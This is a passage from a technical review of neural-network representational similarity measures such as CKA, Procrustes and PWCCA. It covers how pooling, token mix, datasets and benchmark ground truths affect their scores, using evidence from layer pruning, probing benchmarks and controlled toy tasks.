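The lower values for code are also hard to interpret. Two programs share more tokens than two sentences do, but even with 50 rows, unrelated layers with 50 effective dimensions would have a CKA of 0.5. Reporting the token counts and comparing each score with one from shuffled tokens would resolve much of this uncertainty. The current values do not show that languages converge. They also do not show that CKA is free of length effects, because its small-sample bias changes with the number of shared tokens. Replacing mean-pooled cosine with this version of CKA changed the measure, the pooling and the selection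 of tokens at the same time, so the drop in explained variance cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

### Pooling and layer removal

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) offers a practical test of pooling by using layer similarities to decide which half of a language model's layers to remove. The method computes the similarity of every pair of layers, sorts the layers into groups, and keeps the layer in each group whose input and output differ most, measured by cosine. A short round of fine-tuning then repairs some of the damage. If the similarity scores identify redundant layers, the shortened model should have low perplexity.

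For three models, the researchers compared mean-pooled vectors with a version that gives every token its own row. The table gives the perplexities, including those for ShortGPT, an existing method that removes the layers that change their input least.

| Model | Uncompressed | Mean-pooled | Every token | ShortGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.67 | 26.65 | 36.83 | 44.92 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.40 | 35.25 | 41.20 | 42.75 |
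| Mistral-7B | 5.36 | 32.16 | 29.86 | 28.36 |

Mean pooling worked better than keeping every token for Qwen and LLaMA. Keeping every token worked better for Mistral, but ShortGPT worked better than either. Usama and Jung attribute the exception to Mistral's sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited span of preceding text. In Mistral, 5 percent of the positions account for 68.4 percent of the variance across positions, compared with 14.2 percent in Qwen and 15.8 percent in LLaMA. Mistral's largest outlier is about nine times as large as theirs. They argue that averaging discards the information at those few positions.

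This explanation is doubtful because the texts were only 128 tokens long. The original Mistral 7B had a window of 4,096 tokens, so it would have attended to the whole text, like the other two models. A few tokens with very long vectors could produce the same concentration of variance, but they would also dominate CKA on unpooled rows. The perplexity difference for Mistral is also small, at 2.3 points, with standard deviations between runs of 1.2 and 1.9.

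The two versions also use different similarity measures, cosine similarity for the mean-pooled version and CKA for the every-token version. In a separate test on Qwen, Usama and Jung applied both measures to mean-pooled vectors, with a different rule for choosing which layer to keep. Perplexity was 35.01 with cosine and 48.92 with CKA. The choice of measure alone can therefore make a larger difference than the one in the table, so the Qwen result may have little to do with pooling.

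Their central finding, based on mean-pooled CKA in thirteen models, is that similar layers are often far apart. Among pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8, there are 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-neighbouring pairs as neighbouring ones. But most pairs of layers are not neighbours, and neighbouring layers are still much more likely to be similar. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 26 of the 27 neighbouring pairs (96 percent) reach the threshold, compared with 125 of the 351 other pairs (36 percent).

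### When the mix of tokens looks like an effect of depth

Researchers also average over tokens after measuring similarity or accuracy at each position, and the mix of tokens can then distort the result. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this for layer ablation, in which researchers disturb some layers and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. The study doesn't use similarity scores, but the problem also applies to CKA with every token as a row.

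One experiment compared GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with solutions, with Wikipedia articles. It disturbed either the first or the last third of each model's layers by moving every block's output 20 percent of the way towards its average at that position, then measured how often the model correctly predicted the token three places ahead. In all five models tested, disturbing early rather than late layers did more relative damage on mathematics than on Wikipedia. This looks like evidence that early layers specialize in mathematics.

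For three of the models, the group split the effect by the type of token the model had to predict. Positive values mean that early layers appear more important for mathematics.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Without whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

The whole positive effect comes from blank spaces, which make up 8 to 10 percent of the tokens to predict in GSM8K and less than 3 percent in Wikipedia. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at 70 to 91 percent of the mathematics positions, regardless of the correct token. Accuracy on actual spaces therefore rose from about 2 percent to between 79 and 95 percent. Disturbing the late layers appeared harmless on mathematics because it produced a frequent token. Giving both collections Wikipedia's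 mix of token types also reversed the effect in Qwen and Llama, though not in Gemma.

The same thing could happen to a layer map, as the arithmetic of the ten-position example shows. Suppose two layers of Llama agree everywhere except at positions where the next token is whitespace, and are unrelated there. If such positions make up 9.5 percent of the mathematics rows and 2.8 percent of the Wikipedia rows, CKA is $0.905^2 \approx 0.82$ on mathematics and $0.972^2 \approx 0.94$ on Wikipedia. A researcher might conclude that the model does more computation between these layers on mathematics problems, although it treats each type of token identically in both collections. Computing a separate score for each token type would reveal the cause.

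### How far similarity carries over to other datasets

The choice of examples raises the same issue for whole texts or images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) examines this with 64 image models and 23 datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to satellite and medical images. The study computes CKA between every pair of models on each dataset, then correlates these scores between datasets to see whether pairs that are relatively similar on one are also relatively similar on another.

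The average correlation between two datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Relative similarity carries over to a considerable degree, but one dataset's scores explain only a little over half of the variance in another's on average. The similarity values themselves changed more. Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity stayed fairly stable, while those in between varied most. RBF CKA and RSA gave similar results, so the variation is not specific to linear CKA.

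Consistency was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest for comparisons between models trained on labelled images and models trained on images with captions. Results on some datasets, particularly aircraft photographs and medical images, agreed poorly with results on almost all others.

The relation between similarity and accuracy also depended on the dataset. On datasets restricted to one domain, such as flowers, models with similar representations had similar accuracy. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of objects, the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA.

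These results concern the final representations of different image models, and layers of one language model may behave differently. Usama and Jung provide some evidence on this by repeating their layer selection for three models with web text, Wikipedia, program code and mathematics papers. At most two of the retained layers changed, and perplexity rose by no more than 0.54. Varying the text length from 64 to 512 tokens in two of the models changed perplexity by at most 0.17. However, the selected layers summarize a layer map only coarsely, so many individual scores could shift without changing which layers the method keeps.

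## Benchmarks that score similarity measures against probes and behaviour

Researchers can test a similarity measure by collecting many representations (activation matrices from different layers or models), measuring how much the representations differ in a functional property, such as linear probe accuracy, and checking whether larger functional differences go with lower similarity scores. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt introduced this method in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021).

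They took two criteria from statistical testing. A measure has sensitivity if it responds to changes that affect what a representation can be used for, and specificity if it ignores changes that do not. To turn these criteria into a number, they convert every score into a distance $d$, for example 1 minus CKA, and choose a function $f$, such as probing accuracy. The representation with the highest $f$ becomes the reference $A$. For every other representation $B$, they compute

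$$|f(A) - f(B)| \quad\text{and}\quad d(A,B),$$

and report the rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if the distances put the representations in the same order as the functional differences, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The reference has to be a good representation because two bad ones can fail in different ways, and so be far apart despite having equal accuracy.

### Two intuitive tests

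Before computing correlations, the group tried each criterion separately on BERT base, a transformer with 12 layers of 768 features.

The specificity test compared models that differed only in their pretraining seed, averaging over five pairs. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was closer to all the other layers of the same model than to layer 7 of the other model. CKA did better, with layer 7 closer to layer 7 of the other model than to layers 4 or 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance was in between, since a layer of the same model had to be four or five layers away from layer 7 before it was farther from it than layer 7 of the other model.

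To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from a layer, smallest first, and trained a probe on the remaining components to classify film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset). They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance between the reduced layer and the intact one exceeded the average distance between seeds. Before any deletion, the probe on the last layer was 80 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for chance.

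| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA detected the change only when about 23 of the 768 components were left. The PWCCA result is notable because its distance between seeds, which sets the threshold, is large.

### Why CKA misses hundreds of deleted components

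CKA's weighting by variance explains this. The earlier formula for one deleted component extends to any set $D$ of them. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the centered Gram matrix, CKA between the intact and the reduced layer is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum_{i\in D}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}.$$

Ding and colleagues scale each matrix to unit norm before computing the squared Procrustes distance, which then depends on the eigenvalues themselves instead of their squares:

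$$2\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum_{i\in D}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}}\right).$$

Suppose the variances of 768 components fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and we keep only the first 23. The 745 we drop account for 48 percent of the variance but only 2.5 percent of the sum of squared eigenvalues. CKA between the full and reduced representations is 0.987, while the squared Procrustes distance is 0.56 out of a maximum of 2.

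### Rank correlations with probes and behaviour

The full benchmark uses four kinds of variation:

- **Seed and depth.** All 12 layers of ten BERT base models give 120 representations. For images, the 14 layers of five ResNet-14 networks give 70. The functional difference is probing accuracy, for language on SST-2 and on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question.
- **Seed and deleted components.** The group reduced each of the ten BERT models to 14 different numbers of components, separately for each of the last five layers.
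- **Fine-tuning seed.** A hundred copies of one pretrained BERT learned MNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They perform alike on MNLI but very differently on HANS, which contains traps for models that rely on shared words. For example, "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "the judge thanked the lawyer".
- **All training randomness.** A hundred smaller BERT models combine ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. The functional difference is accuracy on unusual test sentences with antonyms or numbers. For a hundred ResNets, it is accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures.

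The table gives Spearman rank correlations. PWCCA has no values for images because there were fewer inputs than features.

| What varies | Functional difference | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and depth, BERT | QNLI probe | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and depth, BERT | SST-2 probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | SST-2 probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
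| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | HANS accuracy | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| All randomness, BERT | Antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| All randomness, BERT | Number test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Seed and depth, ResNet | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Seed and depth, ResNet | House-number probe | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Training seed, ResNet | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

The last row uses the values in the appendix of *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, because the paper's main table swaps two of them.

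CKA performs slightly better than the other measures when depth varies, but clearly worse when components are removed. Procrustes is the best or nearly the best measure in almost every case, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a foundation for new measures. They present the last kind of variation separately, as a challenge, because no measure did well on it.

The correlations of about 0.9 for depth come from the easiest test. Probing accuracy in BERT changes a lot with depth and little with the seed, so a measure that only counted the layers between two representations might also do well.

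The HANS result is more surprising because distances computed on ordinary MNLI sentences partly predicted how differently the models would behave on another kind of sentence. It also complicates the idea of specificity, because some of the variation between seeds that PWCCA picks up is related to differences in behaviour. Plain CCA averages 0.58 over the 12 layers, about the same as PWCCA.

CKA's result on HANS depends heavily on the layer. The correlation reaches 0.66 in layer 7, as high as for the other measures, but drops to 0.19 in layer 12, where PWCCA's is still 0.57. Resampling the hundred models showed that, in layers 8 to 12, PWCCA was significantly better than Procrustes, and Procrustes significantly better than CKA. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning makes the MNLI answer the largest source of variance near the output. All the models mostly get that answer right, so their CKA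 similarity would be high even if they differ in smaller components that matter for HANS. No published result tests this explanation on these models.

### ReSi and its six tests

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *ReSi*, a benchmark with six tests, 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images.

Two of these use the models' predictions as ground truth. They compare ten models per dataset that differ only in their training seed, and correlate the dissimilarity of each pair with either the difference in accuracy or how much the individual predictions differ. Accuracy alone can miss differences between models, because two models can both be right 90 percent of the time and make different mistakes.

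Three tests use models deliberately trained to differ, with five models in each condition. A similarity measure should score two models from the same condition as more similar than two from different conditions. In *label randomization*, some models learned the true labels and others had to memorize random ones. In *shortcut affinity*, the training data contained a cue to the label, such as an extra token at the start of a sentence, and the cue was more reliable in some conditions than in others. In *augmentation*, the models saw different amounts of distortion, such as deleted and swapped words. The result is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every pair from the same condition scores higher than every pair from different conditions. Random scores would give about 0.29 with three conditions and 0.44 with two.

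The last test, *layer monotonicity*, stays within one model and requires similarity to fall as the distance between two layers grows.

No measure ranked first for language, images and graphs alike. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a neighbourhood measure, ranked first for images. It takes each input's ten nearest neighbours in both representations and computes the share they have in common. Distance correlation was the most consistent, ranking second for language and images and third for graphs. It works like CKA but starts from the Euclidean distances between inputs instead of their inner products.

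### What first place for language means

The language tests used BERT, ALBERT (a variant of BERT) and SmolLM2 (a GPT-style model with 1.7 billion parameters), all fine-tuned on SST-2 or MNLI. The table shows results for BERT on SST-2, with the CLS token as the representation. The first two rows and the last are correlations, and the others are areas under the precision–recall curve.

| Test | CKA | Distance correlation | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard | Best of all 24 |
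|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Output difference | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Label randomization | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Shortcut affinity | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Layer monotonicity | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

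CKA doesn't rank first in any row here. It ranks first overall for language because the overall ranking uses the median and CKA does reasonably well in most settings. On shortcuts it scores only a little above chance, so it barely separates BERT models that rely on a giveaway token from models that read the review.

The same measure can perform well or poorly depending on the model. For SmolLM2, CKA reaches 0.87 on the shortcut test with SST-2 and 0.94 with MNLI. CKA's correlation with accuracy differences ranges from −0.06 for BERT to 0.66 for ALBERT, both on SST-2, and is statistically significant in only two of the six combinations of model and dataset.

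Pooling again affects the scores. In the detailed results of *ReSi*, CKA separates ALBERT models trained on true and random MNLI labels with a score of 0.84 when applied to the CLS token, but only 0.43 when applied to the average over all tokens. Scaling can also change the outcome. Procrustes distance scores 0.49 on label randomization in the table above, where the matrices are scaled to unit norm, and 0.86 without that step. Memorizing random labels evidently changed the overall size of the activations, and the normalization removes this difference.

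Layer monotonicity is a weak test for transformers, because similarity along a residual stream tends to fall with distance between layers anyway. A perfect score for PWCCA on this test is therefore weak evidence that it can locate a computation.

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, show how little a good benchmark result may reveal about sensitivity. They report the best results so far in several settings of ReSi, and on the tests of out-of-distribution accuracy from Ding and colleagues, with new variants of CKA and distance correlation. One variant turns each Gram matrix into the transition probabilities of a random walk between inputs, then lets the walk take $t$ steps. For a centered Gram matrix $K$ and $N$ inputs, the transition matrix is

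$$P = \tfrac1N \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \alpha K,$$

where $\alpha$ is a scale factor that keeps all entries nonnegative. Since $K\mathbf{1} = 0$, the cross terms vanish when we multiply $P$ by itself, and centering $P^t$ leaves $\alpha^t K^t$. The new score is therefore simply the cosine between $K^t$ and $L^t$.

Raising $K$ to a power raises its eigenvalues to the same power, which makes the largest components more dominant. In the example with 745 deleted components, two steps raise the score from 0.987 to 0.99999. This variant should therefore do very badly on the component-deletion test, however well it does on other tests. Another variant compares whole networks by multiplying the transition matrices of several layers. This suppresses what is specific to one layer, so it cannot help determine what a particular block adds.

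### Separating families of models

A third kind of ground truth is how a model was designed and trained. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) grouped 35 image models pretrained on ImageNet by architecture and training method. The main families are convolutional networks and transformers, each trained with or without labels, and two hybrid designs form their own families. By this standard, a good measure gives high similarity within a family and low similarity between families.

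They quantify the separation as

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}})}},$$

the gap between the two average similarities in units of their typical spread.

| Measure | Separation $d'$ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of individual units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
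| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit one representation to another, separation falls as the fit becomes more flexible. Soft matching only pairs up units, Procrustes also allows rotation, and regression allows any linear map. The measures showed a similar pattern when used to distinguish regions of the visual cortex in scans of four people looking at 1,000 photographs.

Wu and colleagues also merged all seven measures into one network of similarities, which raised $d'$ to 12.42. Averaging the measures did not produce a similar gain. The merging procedure strengthens links between near neighbours and weakens the rest, so some of the increase may come from sharpening clusters that were already there. The merged network also grouped all the models trained without labels into one cluster, although the benchmark counts the convolutional networks and transformers among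 them as separate families.

The low scores for regression and CCA may not reflect a defect in these measures. If two families contain the same linearly accessible information, arranged with different variances, a probe works equally well on both. A measure that scores them as similar then fails this benchmark but correctly predicts the probe's performance. Wu and colleagues consider this possibility, but leave open whether the families share such information or the measures miss a difference between them.

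### From many pairs to one layer

The choice of ground truth can reverse the ranking of similarity measures. When components were deleted, PWCCA did best of three measures and CKA did worst. In ReSi's language results, CKA came first of 24 and PWCCA came 17th. At separating families, CKA came second of seven and PWCCA came sixth. The deletion test is the most relevant one for judging whether a similarity score predicts probe results.

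There is also a limit to how high these correlations can go. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* estimates how often two representations have nearly equal task accuracy at each level of similarity. It reports that the probability approaches 1 as similarity does, but that nearly equal accuracy is also common at low similarity. Dissimilar pairs with nearly equal accuracy combine a large distance with almost no functional difference, which lowers the correlation even for a measure that describes the representations accurately.

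A measure with a high correlation can still get many individual comparisons wrong. Ding and colleagues also report Kendall's $\tau$, another rank correlation. Ignoring ties, $(1+\tau)/2$ is the probability that the distances to the reference put two randomly chosen representations in the right order. For CKA, that probability is 84 percent on the QNLI depth test, 78 percent with deleted components, 66 percent on HANS and 54 percent on the number test, where it is barely better than chance.

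The errors may also be concentrated between neighbouring layers, where a reader of layer maps needs precision. Suppose a 12-layer model's functional difference from some reference grows steadily with depth, and a measure swaps the order of layers 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on up to 11 and 12. The measure misorders six of the 11 neighbouring pairs, yet its Spearman correlation with the functional difference is still 0.96.

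Few of the comparisons these benchmarks score are between layers of the same model. The BERT depth test compares the reference layer with 119 others, 108 of which belong to other models. ReSi uses only the last hidden layer, except in the monotonicity test, where the ground truth is the distance between layers and not what they encode. Klabunde and colleagues chose the last layer for a practical reason. They could tell from a model's predictions whether its last layer relies on a shortcut, but not whether an earlier one, such as layer 5, already does. They suggest extending the tests by training probes on earlier layers.

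Accuracy is also a coarse ground truth for claims about a single layer. Sentiment probes can be equally accurate on two layers when only one layer encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and none of these benchmarks would count that as a difference. To evaluate a similarity measure on such a claim, researchers need to know which variables the task requires and when each becomes available, as they can for transformers trained on synthetic languages.

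## Controlled tasks with known solutions

When a similarity score and a probe disagree on natural text, it is hard to tell which one is misleading. The score may reflect a variable that the model uses but nobody probed for. On a controlled task, the experimenter writes the rule that generates the inputs, so they know the answer to every input, the intermediate values that lead to it, and the variables that don't affect it. They can also vary one of these while keeping the others fixed, which is rarely possible with sentences collected from the web.

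Bracket languages are a common choice. A Dyck language consists of strings in which every bracket closes in the right order, such as "([])[]". The correct closing bracket matches the type of the most recent bracket still open, which is the round one after the prefix "[]([]". Nesting depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, is a useful intermediate variable. The types of the pairs already closed are nuisance variables.

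In 2021, Yao and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that solves this task. The first attention layer computes the depth at each position, and the first MLP gives every depth its own direction. The second attention layer uses these directions to find the most recent bracket that is still open. A trained network may use a different algorithm that produces the same answers, so researchers still have to check what their own networks do.

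### More similar keys, less similar predictions

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 bracket types and a nesting depth of at most 10. Each layer had one attention head and one MLP. The vectors had 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 features, with three random initializations per width. The second layer's attention head generally attended to the matching bracket, as in the construction by Yao and colleagues.

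Two generalization splits tested the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening partners. One contained opening and closing patterns that were absent from the training data. The other contained strings that reach a depth of 10 or more, drawn from a language that allows up to 20. All the models became almost perfect on the new patterns, but accuracy on the deep strings varied between models and during training.

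The group then compared models of the same width using the keys and queries of the second attention layer. Each position in an attention head produces a query and a key, and the head attends most to positions whose keys have a large inner product with the current query. The keys and queries in these models encode depth, so they seemed the natural place to look for differences in behaviour. To compare the models' behaviour, the group counted how often two models predicted the same token where the correct next token was a closing bracket.

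By the end of training, wider models had more similar keys and queries as measured by CKA, but their predictions on the generalization splits agreed less. PWCCA and Procrustes ranked the widths differently from CKA, so a researcher using either of them could have reached a different conclusion.

Lower accuracy may explain part of the drop in agreement. Two models with unrelated errors agree on about 81 percent of positions if each is 90 percent accurate, and on about half if each is 70 percent accurate. The widest models' accuracy on deep strings peaked early and then fell, which would lower their agreement regardless of any change in their keys. Even so, CKA did not detect that these models had come to fail in different ways.

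One possible reason is that the failures affect few rows of the activation matrix. A string that reaches depth 12 passes through depths 1 to 11 on the way up and again on the way down, so many positions in the deep strings have familiar depths. In the group's plot of one wide model's keys and queries, the unfamiliar depths were less clearly separated than the familiar ones. Two models could differ at the unfamiliar depths and still have high CKA over all positions, as in the earlier example of layers that differ at one position in ten.

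Keys can also differ without any effect on attention. For a query $q$, a key $k$ and any invertible matrix $A$,

$$q^\top k = (A^{-\top} q)^\top (A k),$$

so transforming all the keys by $A$ and all the queries by the inverse transpose of $A$ leaves every attention score unchanged. CKA between the old and new keys can nevertheless be low. A comparison of keys alone can therefore underestimate how similar two attention heads are, while a comparison over all positions can overestimate it.

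The CKA of the second MLP's output gave a better match, changing over training in a similar way to the agreement between predictions on deep strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this MLP might matter more for the differences in prediction than the keys and queries. However, they identified it by comparing several components with the known behaviour, so the match would need to be confirmed on new models or another task.

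### An easy variable and a hard one

Whereas the bracket models differed in what they could do, a second approach is to train networks that compute every variable correctly, then measure how much each variable contributes to the activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer MLP, which has no attention, on 32 binary inputs. The network had to report an easy variable, the value of one input, and a hard variable, which was 1 if the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant.

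The network learned both variables perfectly, as tested on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each variable explained. For a variable $f$, they fitted a linear regression from its value to the centered activations $\phi$ and computed

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W f - \phi\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi\|^2}$$

on separate data. This reverses the direction of a probe.

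In a later discussion of the same experiment, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy variable's share of the variance was over 50 percent and the hard one's was around 5 percent. The final layer uses the two variables in the same way, as inputs to separate linear classifications. Yet the easy variable's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard one was improving fastest.

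These shares are enough to make CKA nearly blind to the hard variable. Suppose each variable has its own direction, with variances of 0.5 and 0.05, and the rest of the variance is spread thinly over many directions that different networks do not share. CKA between this layer and that of a network with only the easy variable, again at 0.5, is about

$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.05^2}\,\cdot 0.5} \approx 0.995.$$

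With a network that has only the hard variable at 0.5, it is about 0.10.

Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern with RSA. In the 2025 paper, a network trained on both variables looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. The networks trained only on the hard variable did not look particularly similar even to one another. In the 2024 paper, two networks that computed the same pair of hard variables could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results.

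The output layer used the hard variable. For each variable, the researchers computed the difference between the average activations with the variable present and absent, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This flipped the network's answer for that variable on every test input and left the other answer unchanged, except when the change was extremely large. The hard variable needed a smaller change than the other. For a balanced binary variable, the explained variance is proportional to the squared length of the difference vector, so a tenth of the variance corresponds to a vector about a third as long.

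With only the two largest principal components kept, the network still output the easy variable perfectly but was at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four. Any method that begins by discarding small components, including SVCCA, can therefore remove a variable the network uses. The 2025 paper also warns against ignoring variance altogether, since most dimensions in such a network are irrelevant to its output.

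### What determines a variable's share of the variance

Learning order explains part of the difference. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard variable first, the gap narrowed, but the easy variable still explained more variance. Training on the easy variable first changed little, because the network learns it first anyway.

The other part of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard variable in many ways. It can recognize particular combinations of the four inputs and add them up, without having a strong direction for whether the inputs' sum is odd or even until late in the computation. The researchers therefore measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of these inputs. This closed the gap when the network had learned the hard variable first, and in some cases the hard variable's inputs then explained slightly more variance. The gap remained when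 the network learned both variables together.

Two networks with the same final accuracy can thus have different similarity scores because they learned the same variables in a different order. Variables present in 10 percent of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. Part of this difference is arithmetic. A binary variable present in a fraction $p$ of the inputs contributes $p(1-p)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance, where $\Delta$ is the difference between its two average activation vectors. With the same $\Delta$, a variable at 10 percent contributes 36 percent as much as one at 50 percent. A test set with a different mix of inputs would change each variable's share of the variance, and therefore CKA, even if the network stayed the same.

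In transformers, a variable's position in the output also affected how much variance it explained. The group trained encoder-decoder transformers, which process the whole input and then write the answers one after another, to report eight properties of a letter sequence, using 128 datasets with the properties in random order. Just before the output, properties reported earlier generally explained more variance than those reported later. Position had little effect at the end of the encoder.

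The same variable can also dominate one part of a transformer and be minor in another. When the group trained transformers to classify bracket strings, maximum depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, but the type of the first bracket explained the most near the output. With English-like sentences, the number of possible answers also mattered. A noun's identity explained more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, perhaps because each possible noun needs its own logit.

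These biases are common but not universal. Networks trained with Adam, a widely used training method, and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units, slightly favoured the hard variable by the end of training. Among image networks that named the colour, texture and shape of a single object, those without residual connections favoured colour, the easiest property to learn, while ResNets, which have them, favoured shape. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that residual connections may strengthen properties that require combining information over a large area, but the preference for shape disappeared in a task with three objects and two possible answers. Researchers therefore cannot apply one fixed correction to every layer map.

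### Different geometry, similar dynamics

The hard-variable networks suggest that networks with a low similarity score can still behave alike. Recurrent networks, which read their input step by step and carry a state vector from each step to the next, provide a larger test because researchers can examine how that state evolves. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, covering every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four regularization strengths and 30 random seeds.

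In one task, the network had to store the last nonzero value, $+1$ or $-1$, on each of three input channels, which gives $2^3 = 8$ possible memories. To see how the network did this, the researchers looked for fixed points, which are states that don't change while the input is constant. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each memory, and unstable ones between them that direct the state towards the right memory when an input arrives.

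They turned this structure into a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as edges. The graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions, but SVCCA separated the same networks by both properties, and CKA gave similar groupings. When the networks had to produce a sine wave of a given frequency, their states circled one fixed point per frequency in every architecture, yet SVCCA again grouped the networks by architecture and activation function.

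The memory task nearly requires eight stable states, so some of the agreement between graphs was to be expected. The routes through the unstable points are more informative. The method deliberately discards exact distances. It also works only if the networks have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers excluded fewer than 10 percent of the networks in this task.

The results were less uniform on the third task, in which the network received two noisy signals and had to add up the one indicated by a cue. All the architectures used a similar strategy, storing the running total along an approximate line of fixed points, but the arrangement of these points varied with the activation function. Networks with gates, which control how much of the old state to keep, also spread the total over more dimensions. Some of the differences that SVCCA detected may therefore reflect real differences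 in implementation.

SVCCA is harder to defend as a measure of shared function when the comparison includes untrained networks. On the third task, trained networks with the ReLU activation function were closer under SVCCA to untrained ReLU networks than to trained networks that used tanh, another activation function. The activation function affected the score more than learning the task did. ReLU outputs cannot be negative, while tanh outputs range from $-1$ to $1$, so the two kinds of network differ somewhat in geometry before training starts.

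### Random seeds as a baseline

To judge whether a CKA score between two designs is low, we need to know how similar networks of the same design are. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) provides this baseline for small transformers trained on a grammar for Python-like code. The paper compares 30 models trained on the full grammar from the start with 30 that first trained on a subgrammar, a set of rules for one component of the code. Both groups trained for the same total number of epochs. The table gives the average CKA over all 435 pairs of models in each condition, with every token of the full-grammar strings as a row.

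| Model and length of subgrammar training | Attention, full grammar only | Attention, subgrammar first | MLP, full grammar only | MLP, subgrammar first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 10 epochs | 0.258 | 0.281 | 0.535 | 0.534 |
| Two layers, 20 epochs | 0.249 | 0.303 | 0.535 | 0.511 |
| Four layers, 10 epochs | 0.249 | 0.323 | 0.469 | 0.491 |

The attention outputs of identically trained models have a CKA of only about 0.25. A score of 0.25 between the attention outputs of two different designs would therefore be weak evidence that the designs work differently. The same score between their MLP outputs would be stronger evidence, because the baseline for MLP outputs is about twice as high.

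Starting with the subgrammar made the attention outputs more similar between seeds but barely changed the similarity of the MLP outputs. The largest increase was in the four-layer model, where CKA rose by 30 percent according to the values in the table, although the paper reports 8.3 percent. Starting with the subgrammar lowered the final loss for some two-layer models but not for the four-layer ones, so the rise in similarity did not depend on better performance.

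Schulz and colleagues compared the embeddings of whole strings by cosine similarity to find out what the models had in common. In the attention layers of models trained first on the subgrammar, strings from the subgrammar and strings without it each formed tighter groups, and the two groups were further apart. This fits their view that the early training left a lasting trace of the grammar's structure, but cosine similarity is also a similarity measure and does not test whether a model uses that structure. They acknowledge that CKA alone does not identify which features are shared.

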